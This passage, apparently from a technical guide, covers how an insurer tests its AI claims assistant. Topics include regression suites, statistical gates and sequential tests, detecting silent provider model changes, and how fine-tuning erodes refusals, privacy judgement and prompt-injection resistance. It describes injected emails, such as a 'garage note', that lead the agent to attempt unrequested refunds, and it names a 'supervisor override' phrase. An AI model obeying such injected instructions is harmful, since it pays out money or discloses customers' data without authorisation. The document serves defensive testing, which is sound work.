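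More data therefore helps a great deal with common failures, but very rare ones soon require an impossible number of tries. If the insurer can run at most 100,000 independent tries, a clean result can't even halve the odds once p is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur advises developers to stop asking for larger tests at that point and find another kind of evidence.

A more skilled attacker can provide more evidence than a larger set of prompts. Suppose a red team would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If it fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. Kaur calculates that a fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts to match this at p = 0.1%. But if the team would break a safe system 85% of the time, its failure would reduce the odds by only a third. A high attack success rate alone is therefore little indication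 of how useful the attacker is as a test.

The insurer can estimate the 90% by having the red team attack a copy of the assistant with known weaknesses, such as one without the filter or the confirmation button. If the team can't break that copy, its failure to break the real system is not reassuring. The 10% is harder to estimate because the insurer needs a system it already knows is acceptably safe. Kaur chose both figures to illustrate the formula and did not measure them for any real team.

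### Rare but severe outcomes

On the most favourable reading of its tests, the insurer would put the rate of unrequested payments below 0.1%. If it receives 100 attacks a day, or 36,500 a year, that limit still allows about 36 successful attacks a year. The insurer might accept these if each cost £40, for a total of less than £1,500, but it could not accept them if each disclosed a stranger's medical details.

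The insurer would need about 110,000 independent tries without a success to support a limit of one success a year. This arithmetic supports the OWASP AI Exchange's warning about severe outcomes that testers seldom see. In a test of ordinary size, testers will usually see none, whether the true number is zero or dozens a year.

Multiplying the failure rates of the model and the confirmation step avoids this problem only if the two failures are unrelated, and the same email can cause both. The model attempted a refund or message in 0.8% of runs. If the confirmation step fails once in 1,000 times, multiplying gives a combined rate of 8 in a million. But in the red team's test with the garage note, the confirmation step let through two of eight attempts. At that failure rate, the combined figure would be 0.2%, or 250 times higher.

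The insurer can do more about severe outcomes by restricting what a successful attack can achieve. It already has the £50 limit and the permission rules in the search service, and a daily cap on total refunds would limit the loss even if one email worked 1,000 times. Rules like these reduce the harm without relying on an estimate of how often attacks will succeed.

A single success also needs different treatment when the harm is severe. One success in 520 independent tries is mild evidence of a low rate, since a true rate of 1% would produce about five. For doctored photographs, the fraud team can reasonably count it as one success and carry on. If the success discloses medical records, the insurer has learned that such a disclosure is possible, and the 519 failed tries don't change that. The insurer should find the route that allowed the disclosure and close it before release.

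## Automating regression checks

The insurer's developers edit prompts, filters and tools every week, and any edit can reopen a route to a forbidden harm that an earlier fix had closed. Nobody could rerun thousands of test emails by hand after each edit, so the insurer automates the reruns.

### What goes into the suite

The core of the regression suite is a fixed set of 500 cases, made up of the 300 malicious emails and 200 honest refund requests from the test plan. Nobody edits these cases, so that June's results can be compared with May's.

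Running the same set of prompts on each release can reveal unexpected regressions. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight releases of commercial models with the same 726 adversarial prompts and collected more than 82,000 human ratings of the answers. Attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models than against their predecessors, so a buyer can't assume that an upgrade is safer.

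Every confirmed finding also becomes a permanent test case, kept in a separate list so that adding cases doesn't change the core tests. An Anthropic course page recommends that the team responsible for an incident write the test for it. The insurer's list includes the garage note and a few rewordings of it, in case a developer fixed the problem by blocking one phrase. The suite runs the original note 30 times because it made the refund service pay in only 10% of runs.

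Developers who see the same cases every night will gradually tune the system to them, even if they don't mean to cheat. If a malicious email gets through because it contains the words "supervisor override", the quickest fix is to add those words to the filter. The head of security therefore keeps some cases hidden. Each month, testers write 120 new malicious emails, randomly choose 60 for the hidden set and give the developers the other 60. Developers learn only how many hidden cases failed in each category. If the system passes 59 of the open emails but only 51 of the hidden ones, the developers have probably fixed particular emails without fixing the underlying weakness. After the release, the testers move the hidden emails to the open set and write new ones.

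### What runs when

The full suite is too slow to run after every edit, so the insurer divides it:

| When | What runs | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | Unit tests of the permission rules, refund limits and file loader; replays of recorded incidents; 50 emails from the core, once each | 10 minutes |
| Every night | All 500 core cases, with ten runs of each email; all past findings | One night |
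| Before each release | Hidden cases; adaptive attacks; edited photographs; attempts to extract transcripts | Several days |

Running fifty emails once can reveal only a large failure, such as a filter that no longer loads. The nightly run is for finding smaller failures.

A "change" here includes edits to the files that steer the agent as well as to program code. The Anthropic course runs its example suite on a schedule and whenever anyone edits those files, because they affect the agent's behaviour as much as code does. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, to make the answers shorter. According to Anthropic, the instruction, combined with other prompt changes, made the agent worse at coding, and the company withdrew it four days later. The insurer should therefore run its suite after any edit to the system prompt, the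 filter's threshold or the description of a tool.

### Gates for separate risks

A gate is an automatic check that blocks a release when a result misses its threshold. If the insurer had one gate for the average score, the system could get better at honest refunds and worse at resisting attacks, yet still pass. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a framework that avoids this. Its production contracts state in measurable terms what the system must do, and its test suite measures each category of risk separately. Compatibility gates then compare each result with its contract and send any violation to a person for review.

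Their example is an assistant that writes server software. Its database code must pass more than 95% of unit tests, all of its structured output must be in the right format, and its code must have no security violations. The insurer can use the pass thresholds in its test plan as separate gates. For attempts by the model that another control stops, the gate enforces the limit of 30 in 3,000 runs and also blocks a release if significantly more emails cause attempts than in the previous release. Comparing each release only with the previous one would miss a slow decline. A loss of half a point a month might not look alarming, but it would add up to six points in a year. The insurer therefore also compares each release with the first one it approved.

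Chishti and colleagues tested their framework on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. The prompts covered authentication, data validation and structured output. Database and authentication code was stable across models, while structured output varied much more. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data that a receiving program wouldn't expect, failures that a single average could have hidden.

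The trial was small and mostly manual, and the researchers set the thresholds by intuition. In one case, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers took this as a sign that the provider had changed the model without announcing it. Chance could explain it just as well, because a model that writes unsafe code one time in five will pass three runs in a row about half the time.

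### Comparing two versions case by case

Suppose that May's version of the assistant passed 490 of the 500 core cases and June's passes 478. An email counts as passed only if the model attempts nothing forbidden in any of its ten runs. The pass rate has fallen by just 2.4 points, from 98.0% to 95.6%. To judge whether this is chance, the insurer looks at what happened to each case:

| | June passes | June fails |
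|---|---|---|
| **May passed** | 472 | 18 |
| **May failed** | 6 | 4 |

A test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947 ignores the 476 cases with the same result in both months. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 24 changed cases would be as likely to get worse as to get better, like the toss of a coin. The chance of 18 or more heads in 24 tosses is about 1.1%. Doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives the two-sided p-value:

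p = 2 × [C(24,18) + C(24,19) + … + C(24,24)] / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.02

C(24,18) is the number of ways to choose 18 cases out of 24. The insurer would see a result this lopsided only about 2% of the time if nothing had really changed.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends this test for checking whether a faster or cheaper version of a model has lost accuracy. Treating the two scores as unrelated samples overstates the uncertainty, by a factor of about 2.2 in a case the paper considers typical, so real declines look like noise. For the insurer, the overstatement is only about 14%, because nearly all its cases pass in both months. The paper uses a one-sided version, which tests only for decline. The insurer prefers the two-sided version because a sudden improvement also needs explaining, and may mean, for example, that the judge has changed.

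The number of changed cases means little by itself. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same settings, 1.3% of the cases changed between right and wrong. The software around many models also inserts today's date into the system prompt, which can have a larger effect. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested six fairly small models and found that moving the date by one day changed the result on a median of 4.3% of items, which would be about 21 of the insurer's 500 cases. Most such changes cancel out, so the test compares the number of cases that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right.

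The date matters even more for stored attacks. On one small model, Zahran and colleagues found that switching to another plausible date stopped 15–32% of the successful jailbreaks they had reproduced from working. A past finding can therefore look fixed when only the date has changed. None of the 11 evaluation tools they examined keeps the date constant by default, so the insurer has to set it. It uses the same date in every comparison, then runs the past findings again with the current date, since the live system receives that date.

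Breaking the 24 changed cases down by category reveals more:

| | Newly fail | Newly pass | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails | 17 | 2 | 0.0007 |
| Honest requests | 1 | 4 | 0.38 |

June's model seems to pay out more readily. It completes legitimate refunds that May's model didn't, and also follows instructions in more of the malicious emails.

The fixed limit of 30 attempts could have missed this. In May, two emails caused an attempt in all ten runs and four others in one run each, for a total of 24. Suppose that in June the two worst emails cause no attempts, the other four still cause one each, and 17 new ones also cause one each. The total falls to 21, which looks like progress, even though the number of emails that can cause an attempt has risen from six to 21.

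The p-value for the emails is probably too small, because the test treats them as independent. If 12 of the 17 use the same technique, they are closer to one new weakness than to 12. A result that isn't significant can still need attention. Five new failures and no new passes give a p-value of 0.06, but the assistant team should read those five cases.

### The cost of many gates

Suppose the insurer has 40 comparisons like this one, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. If the checks run every night, even a single check would raise at least one false alarm in 79% of 30-night months. Developers who keep finding nothing wrong after an alarm will soon start to override the gates.

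The cheapest remedy is to let fewer checks block a release. A check that corresponds to no requirement can simply report its result. The insurer has several options for the others:

- **Ask for stronger evidence.** The Holm-Bonferroni method sorts the 40 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/40, or 0.00125, the next with 0.05/39, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5%. June's result for the emails would still count as a decline, but the result for all 500 cases together would not.
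- **Repeat a failed check.** If a check blocks the release only when a fresh, independent run also fails, its false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.25%. The chance of at least one false alarm among the 40 falls to about 10%.
- **Combine the checks.** Kübler and colleagues offer three ways. They can pool all the cases into one test, test whether the worst decline in any category is larger than chance would produce, or merge the p-values by a method of the statistician Ronald Fisher. Pooling works best when everything gets slightly worse, and testing the worst decline works best when one category does.

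In experiments, these methods detected a drop of only 0.3 points across about 20,000 questions and raised no alarm when the researchers simply reran the model or changed the hardware.

Each remedy makes it easier to miss a real decline. If one run detects a given decline 80% of the time, two runs will both detect it only 64% of the time. In a security test, that can be worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm may cause a day's delay while a missed decline may expose customers' private data. The insurer should repeat failed checks for honest refunds but accept more false alarms in checks for data disclosure. It needs no correction for false alarms when an unrequested payment has actually been made, because one ledger entry is enough to confirm it.

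### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

A fixed test uses the same number of runs even if the answer is obvious early on. In sequential testing, the evidence is checked after every run, and the test stops once there is enough to decide. The standard method, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, compares how well the results fit an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one.

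Suppose the insurer accepts an attempt by the model in 1% of runs and wants to block a version that makes one in 3%. The tester keeps a score that starts at zero:

- A clean run adds ln(0.97/0.99), or about −0.02.
- An attempt adds ln(0.03/0.01), or about 1.10.
- The version passes if the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or about −2.25.
- The version fails if the score rises to ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.89.

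These limits give an acceptable version about a 5% chance of failing and an unacceptable one about a 10% chance of passing. A version that makes no attempts passes after 111 runs, and each attempt raises the number of clean runs needed to pass by about 54. A version that makes three attempts in the first 20 runs fails. If the insurer wants only a 1% chance of passing an unacceptable version, a version that makes no attempts needs 224 runs to pass.

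The tester can't get the same saving by checking an ordinary p-value after every run and stopping once it is significant. Each check is another chance of a false positive, and only a sequential test accounts for that.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Wald's method to AI agents and adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. If it succeeds in 45 of 50 trials, its true rate could plausibly be between 79% and 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. A gate with only two verdicts would have to pass or fail the agent at this point, without enough evidence for either. With 180 successes in 200 trials, the range narrows enough for the agent to pass.

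The experiments ran 7,605 trials with five models and cost $227. The sequential test needed an average of 22 trials instead of 100, or 78% fewer. However, the agents passed every trial, so the test could stop almost as early as its rules allow. The reduction is smaller when the result is less clear. For example, suppose a test must distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 80%, with the same error rates as above. If the true rate is either of these, a sequential test needs about 54 trials on average by Wald's formulas, while a fixed test needs about 100.

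Bhardwaj also didn't introduce a known regression, so the experiment can't show whether the shorter test would catch one. A second method, which compares "fingerprints" of behaviour such as answer length and tool use, reported a change in 86% of comparisons. Without a known regression, it's unclear how many of those reports would have been worth investigating.

The statistics assume that trials are independent and that the success rate stays constant. Bhardwaj notes that a provider can break these assumptions by reusing stored answers or updating the model partway through a test. Bhardwaj also didn't test agents under attack. The insurer uses a different email for each run, in random order, so that ten runs of one weak email don't decide the result. It uses sequential tests for quick checks between releases and runs the full set before a release.

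### Replaying a recorded failure

An agent's failure can be hard to reproduce because the model may choose different steps the next time. Huo and colleagues say that regression testing for agents needs replay and that current test frameworks offer little support for it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision. A developer can then replay some steps from the recording and run the others live with new code.

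They tested it on six recorded failures, each with a model call, then a tool call, then another model call:

| Task | What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | The agent used the order number as the amount | Limit on the amount |
| Invoice | Wrong currency | Currency check |
| Share trade | The tool read a sum of money as a number of shares | Limit on the trade's value |
| Email | Too many recipients | List of permitted recipients |
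| Payout | Someone had substituted another account | Account check |
| File deletion | The agent deleted a file in use on the live system | Check before deletion |

In the share trade, the customer wanted to sell about $1,000 of shares, but the faulty tool sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test replays the first model call so that the tool receives the same request as before, then runs the tool and the second model call live. The test fails with the old tool and passes with the repaired one, which blocks the sale.

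If the test replayed every step, the repaired tool would never run. The recording would return the $190,000 sale regardless of the new code, so the test would fail both before and after the repair, as it did in all six cases.

Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, one at a time, to see which ones the tests would detect. Partial replay detected 51 and full replay detected none. The 141 changes that partial replay missed did not let the recorded harm happen again. Of these, 110 made no difference to the recorded request, and the other 31 altered only details the test was designed to ignore. But each recording covers a single request, so the tests can still miss a change that breaks the limit for a different amount.

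The researchers wrote the six failures and their fixes themselves and replaced the model with a simple program that always gives the same answer. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism works, but not how many real faults it would catch.

The insurer can use partial replay for the garage note, replaying the model's recorded request for a £40 refund and running the new confirmation step live against the test ledger. This takes a fraction of a second and doesn't require running a model, so the insurer can do it on every change. It can't show whether June's model would still make the request, so the insurer needs the 30 live runs to check that.

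### When a provider changes the model

The insurer runs its own copy of the assistant's model, so the weights change only when the insurer changes them. Many companies instead use a model through a provider's API, and the insurer may do so for the model that judges its test results. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes a provider can make to such a model, including further training, edits to a system prompt and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money.

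These changes may not cause any errors that ordinary monitoring would detect. In an example from *AI Assurance* (2026), a travel assistant has instructions to list non-stop flights first, but after a quiet update it sometimes ignores those instructions. It still answers promptly, and weeks pass before anyone spots the pattern. *AI Assurance* therefore recommends running regression tests continuously, not just at release.

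*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often hosted models change. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 model interfaces from ten providers for more than four months. Some interfaces return the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely next words. These fluctuate around a stable average while the model stays the same, so the researchers looked for sudden shifts in that average. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, and none at OpenAI. All but three affected models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to be the most stable.

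No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two said they couldn't share details, and one of these said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. But it costs only about 14 cents a year per model, compared with $332 for hourly tests with 100 algebra questions. In the laboratory, it could detect a single step of further training. A company can run it every hour and start the full regression suite when it raises an alarm.

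This method works only on interfaces that return the probabilities, and only 23% of those the researchers could reach through one large marketplace did. It can also miss a change that affects only later words. A company that can't use it should run a fixed sample of its suite every night, with several runs per case, because some faults affect only part of the traffic. Chishti and colleagues cite an incident in August 2025 in which a routing error affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a fault affects 16% of requests at random, a check that sends ten requests will miss it about 17% of the time.

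Even a provider with full access can struggle to notice such faults. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published after that incident, Anthropic wrote that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The shorter-answers instruction was one of three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026, and InfoQ (2026) reports that neither internal tests nor staff use caught any of them. The insurer should therefore treat customer complaints as another source of test cases.

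A change reported as silent may have come with a new version label. Chishti and colleagues cite a well-known finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, and they describe the drop as happening without a version change. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled as different. A company that sees a similar drop should check the version name before blaming a hidden update.

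### How a suite decays

A suite can keep passing while it becomes less useful, and the trouble often starts with intermittent failures. In ordinary software, a test that sometimes fails for no clear reason is usually a faulty test, and many teams rerun it automatically until it passes. For an AI system, an intermittent failure may be a real vulnerability. If the suite allows three tries and accepts any pass, an attack that works half the time will go unnoticed in 87.5% of tests. The insurer's suite instead records every run and compares the failure rate with the gate's limit.

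Other cases stop being informative because every version passes them. Kübler and colleagues ran 12,032 test questions ten times each, with some added randomness, and found that 5,604 always gave the same result. Without those questions, they still caught 86% and 89% of the changes in two altered versions of the model. They recommend leaving such questions out of comparisons, since the questions add cost and almost no information. That is reasonable for measuring accuracy but riskier for security, where it is important to know if an attack that has never worked before succeeds. The insurer runs these cases once a week instead of every night and has its testers write harder ones.

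Test cases can also leak into the training data. If conversations from the test system end up in the transcripts used for monthly fine-tuning, the model may learn to recognise the test emails. Its score would then rise even if it were no better at resisting new attacks. The insurer puts a unique string in each test conversation's metadata, where the model can't see it, and searches the transcripts for these strings before every fine-tuning. It replaces any case that has leaked.

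Finally, a change in the judge can look like a change in the system. If the provider updates the model that the insurer uses to recognise leaked personal data, June's assistant could appear worse than May's only because the new judge is stricter. Zahran and colleagues found that even a different date in the prompt can alter a judge's verdicts. Every night, the insurer has the judge rescore 200 old answers that people have labelled. If the verdicts shift, the insurer rescores May's stored answers with the new judge before comparing them with June's.

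## Retesting after retraining or a change of model

When a developer changes the refund limit in ordinary code, colleagues can search for every function that uses the limit and test those. Nobody can trace the effects of the insurer's monthly fine-tuning in the same way. Training adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the answers in the transcripts more likely. The same weights also help the model to ignore an instruction in an email or keep a stranger's details private, so an update can weaken these behaviours even if no transcript involves them.

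Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, show how hard it is to protect one behaviour during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model that had learned to refuse harmful requests, then attacked it in four ways. Their harm score, where lower is safer, was 53.8 when every weight could change. Freezing 10% of the weights, chosen for their relevance to safety, cut the score to 34.0, and freezing 50% cut it to 18.4. Some damage remained because the weights still free to change also carried some of the safe behaviour.

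### Refusals of harmful requests

Most research on this problem measures whether a model still refuses to help with crimes, hate speech and similar requests. This differs from the insurer's security, because a model can write an insult on request without paying out any money. But researchers have studied refusal more than any other learned safeguard, so it is the best guide to how updates damage such safeguards.

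In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model on Alpaca and Dolly, two general question-and-answer datasets with no harmful content, and both models then gave more harmful answers. Larger and newer models show the same effect. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that three models, the largest with 32 billion weights, became substantially more harmful after fine-tuning on Dolly.

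Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each fine-tuning five times, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. They tested two small models, one Llama and one Mistral, on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning always made the models comply more often, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, a Llama model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another, a difference of about 40 requests. A test result therefore applies only to one file of weights. If the insurer trains June's model again on the same transcripts, it has to repeat the tests.

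The effect can also be small. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on general, engineering, legal and cybersecurity data. The average attack success rate rose from 18.8% to between 20.0% and 21.7%. The percentages are consistent with 80 test prompts per attack method. If that was the number, the largest rise for any one method was four prompts, which could be chance. Fine-tuning on two deliberately harmful datasets raised the average to 42.5% and 61.7%.

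Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, found much larger changes. They fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data and averaged the refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| Model | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
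| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small drops for maths may be noise, but the drop of 64.5 points is far too large to be noise.

The insurer fine-tunes every month. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. They tried all six orders and then sent 240 undisguised harmful requests. On average, the share that Mistral 7B fulfilled rose from 52.1% to 68.7%, and the share for Llama 3 8B from 5.8% to 33.5%. Llama's final figure ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%, depending on the order.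 Some steps reversed part of the damage, but no order brought either model back to its starting point.

The rates still rose by 17.5 and 22.9 points when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained the models on three batches of code instead, so the effect doesn't require variety. This test is closer to the insurer's situation, where another batch of the same kind arrives each month.

Their results also show how use case tests can mislead a team that relies on them. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama refused 12.3% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, down from 72.4%. A team that saw only this figure would think the model had improved. The insurer saw a milder version of this pattern in June, when the model completed more honest refunds but also obeyed more malicious emails.

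### Privacy and prompt injection

There is less evidence on security itself, but one study resembles the insurer's case. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on 3,000 real customer support conversations, then used 493 scenarios to test whether the models could tell when sharing personal information was appropriate. Scores fell by 17.1% and 18.9% relative to the original models, which would take a score of 90% down to about 75% or 73%. Training on maths problems had almost no effect.

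Standard tests would have missed the problem. Results for models trained on support conversations or emotional dialogues changed by at most 2% on a benchmark of openly malicious tasks, and the models' general knowledge stayed about the same or improved.

To find the cause, Goel and colleagues wrote two equally useful answers to each of 3,000 office requests. In the first, the assistant used whatever emails and files it could reach, and in the second it asked the user before doing so. Models trained on the first set lost 70.2% of their privacy score on average, while those trained on the second lost less than 1.5%. Neither set contained a privacy violation. The insurer's transcripts could have the same effect as the first set if they show efficient employees looking things up without asking.

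The insurer's permission rules are outside the model, so fine-tuning can't weaken them. But suppose a collision claim contains both drivers' details, and the assistant needs the whole record to answer questions. Whether the assistant tells Anna about the other driver's injuries then depends only on the model, which fine-tuning can change. The insurer therefore adds 100 questions about invented collisions to its tests for R1 and reruns them after every fine-tuning.

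The best evidence on prompt injection comes from a comparison of two ways of training the same model. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a training format that separates text the model should act on from text it should only read. Injections in a task's text succeeded 96.3% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary training and 0.02% of the time with the new format. For injections in tool results, the rates were 52.8% and 3.1%. The two versions' average scores for general ability differed by only 1.4 points.

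Resistance to injection can therefore depend heavily on the last stages of training, and the insurer trains its model further every month. This experiment doesn't measure how much resistance a model loses through ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, so the insurer has to measure that with its own tests for R2.

### New base models, compression and prompts

A company that replaces its base model changes all the weights. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% and depended more on the model's family and training method than on how capable it was, so a higher score on general benchmarks doesn't justify skipping the security tests.

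The competition also showed that 44–81% of attacks that beat the most robust models worked on other models, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. This limits what the insurer can learn from its old emails. If testers developed them against a weaker model, a stronger replacement may resist nearly all of them and still be open to attacks that nobody has tried. Testers therefore need to develop new adaptive attacks for a new base model.

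Developers' published figures for prompt injection, such as those for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Sol, have mostly improved with each release, and clear published cases of a new model doing worse are hard to find. On harmful requests, however, newer GPT and Claude models have done worse than their predecessors.

Quantization changes a model without any new training data by rounding each weight to one of a limited number of values: 256 with eight bits, 16 with four and 4 with two. Fraser and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Kumar and colleagues that suggest two-bit models are more vulnerable than four-bit or eight-bit ones. This is thin evidence for current models and methods, but the precaution is simple. If the insurer compresses its model to save memory, it tests the compressed file instead of the original.

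A new system prompt can greatly affect a model's security even though it leaves the weights unchanged. Deep and colleagues found that security rules protected secrets for much longer when they appeared at both the start and the end of the prompt. But a prompt doesn't always have the same effect as training. Goel and colleagues put up to 256 examples of overeager assistance into the prompt and found no significant loss of privacy, although training on such examples had severely damaged it.

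Prompts are also easier to compare and restore than weights, if someone keeps the old versions. ETSI recommends an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration that affects how the system works.

### How much to rerun

NIST recommends retesting after every retraining, while ETSI recommends a full new security evaluation after a "major" update. NIST's rule avoids having to judge whether an update is small. Whoever makes that judgement often wants to release the model, and the evidence above shows that harmless data and an unremarkable training run can do serious damage.

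The argument for ETSI's rule is based on how long testing can take. If the insurer had to repeat its six-week red-team exercise for every monthly update, it could never finish one before the next model was ready. It would probably test less thoroughly or retrain less often. Slow testing can also harm security directly, because customers keep using the weaker model while a corrected one waits for approval.

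The two rules are compatible, since NIST's wording says when to retest but not how much. The insurer runs a fixed set of tests after every retraining and reserves the full evaluation for major changes. The insurer writes its own definition of "major" before it sees any results. A change is major if it involves:

- a new base model, or a new level of compression;
- a different training method or different settings;
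- a new kind of training data;
- a new tool, or a higher refund limit;
- a change in the monthly results that nobody can explain.

It also runs the full evaluation once a year, because the effects of small updates can add up.

A company that uses a provider's model has less control over when the model changes. ETSI recommends that developers help operators evaluate changes, for example by giving them preview access and interfaces that let them choose a version. The company should ask for both, so it can test the new model while customers still use the old one.

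### Whether anything predicts which tests will change

The insurer could save several days a month if it knew in advance which results an update would alter.

**The size of the update** is a poor guide. Goel and colleagues used 3,000 examples each of maths and customer support, with the same training procedure, and only the support data did much harm. Measuring how far the model has moved internally doesn't work much better. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked a "refusal direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They compared ordinary fine-tuning of Mistral with two versions that mixed 500 safety examples into each task's data:

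| Training | Similarity to the original direction (1 = identical) | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.000 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.737 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| With examples of safe answers to learn | 0.718 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| With the original model's word probabilities to imitate | 0.976 | 46.7% | 18.1% |

Two of the models moved almost equally far from the original, but one became much more compliant, while the other refused nearly all harmful requests and two-thirds of the harmless ones that sounded alarming. Given these figures, the insurer should expect worse results on its use case tests if it adds examples of safe refusals to its training data to make its model less compliant.

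**The kind of data** is more informative, but not enough to justify skipping a test. In experiments by Seth and colleagues, training on maths did little harm and training on general instructions did a lot, but code lowered one model's score by 64.5 points and another's by 0.3. The model's earlier training also matters. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Llama on science questions first, its rate of harmful answers rose to only 10.4%, but when the science questions came last, the rate averaged 47.7%. Pandey and colleagues looked for features of the data, such as toxicity and vocabulary, that predict attack success, but they had only six datasets, two of them deliberately harmful, which is too few for a reliable rule.

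Inspecting the data can still reduce the damage. Goel and colleagues removed the 10% of emotional dialogues that pushed hardest against privacy, which cut the loss in GPT-4o mini from 24.3% to 14.9%, still more than half of the original loss.

**A small early-warning suite** can detect changes only in the behaviours it tests. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only 4 percentage points. On prompts designed to elicit unfair lending, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that justified decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The general test revealed neither the original model's weakness on lending prompts nor the decline after fine-tuning.

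Even tests of the same behaviour can give different results. One medical model in the same study refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in one benchmark and 22.1% in another. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) also found that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the choice of benchmark or judge.

The insurer should therefore use a small suite to reject bad models early, but passing it should not be enough for approval. Suppose that one monthly update in ten weakens a safeguard and the small suite detects 60% of these updates. If the insurer ran no other tests, it would release a weakened model in 4% of months, or about once every two years.

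### Guarantees for model updates

Developers would have less to retest if they could prove that no update within certain limits would break a requirement. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind. The method sets a permitted range around each weight's current value and proves that the model meets a stated standard for any combination of weights within those ranges. Developers can then train on any data with any algorithm, as long as they move each weight that leaves its range back to the nearest permitted value.

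A filter with two weights shows how the proof works. It flags an email if

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0

where x₁ and x₂ describe the email. With w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and an email for which both x₁ and x₂ are 1, the score is 1, so the filter flags it. Now let w₁ range from 1.7 to 2.3 and w₂ from −1.4 to −0.6. The lowest possible score is 1.7 − 1.4 = 0.3, so every permitted filter flags this email. If retraining proposes w₁ = 1.2, the developer sets it to 1.7. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues carry such ranges through all the layers of a network, over a whole set of examples, and search for the widest ranges that still meet the standard.

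The proof covers the examples in the set. To extend it to new examples, the developer needs a margin for chance. For a failure rate of at most δ, with confidence 1 − β and N examples, the worst failure rate within the ranges must satisfy:

worst measured rate ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

With 300 examples, the margin at 95% confidence is 7.1 percentage points, so the insurer can't certify a failure rate below 7.1% even with a perfect result. To certify 1%, the insurer would need about 15,000 examples with no failures anywhere within the ranges.

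The guarantee also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. This is reasonable for ordinary customers but not for attackers, who look for inputs that make the model fail. The original model must already meet the standard, since the method can only preserve good behaviour.

The other obstacle is network size, because the calculated ranges of possible outputs become looser as a network gets deeper and wider. In a deep network, the early layers may end up with almost no freedom to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on a small image network, on the final layer of a larger one, and on single layers that classify text using the fixed output of a language model, but they did not certify updates to a whole language model.

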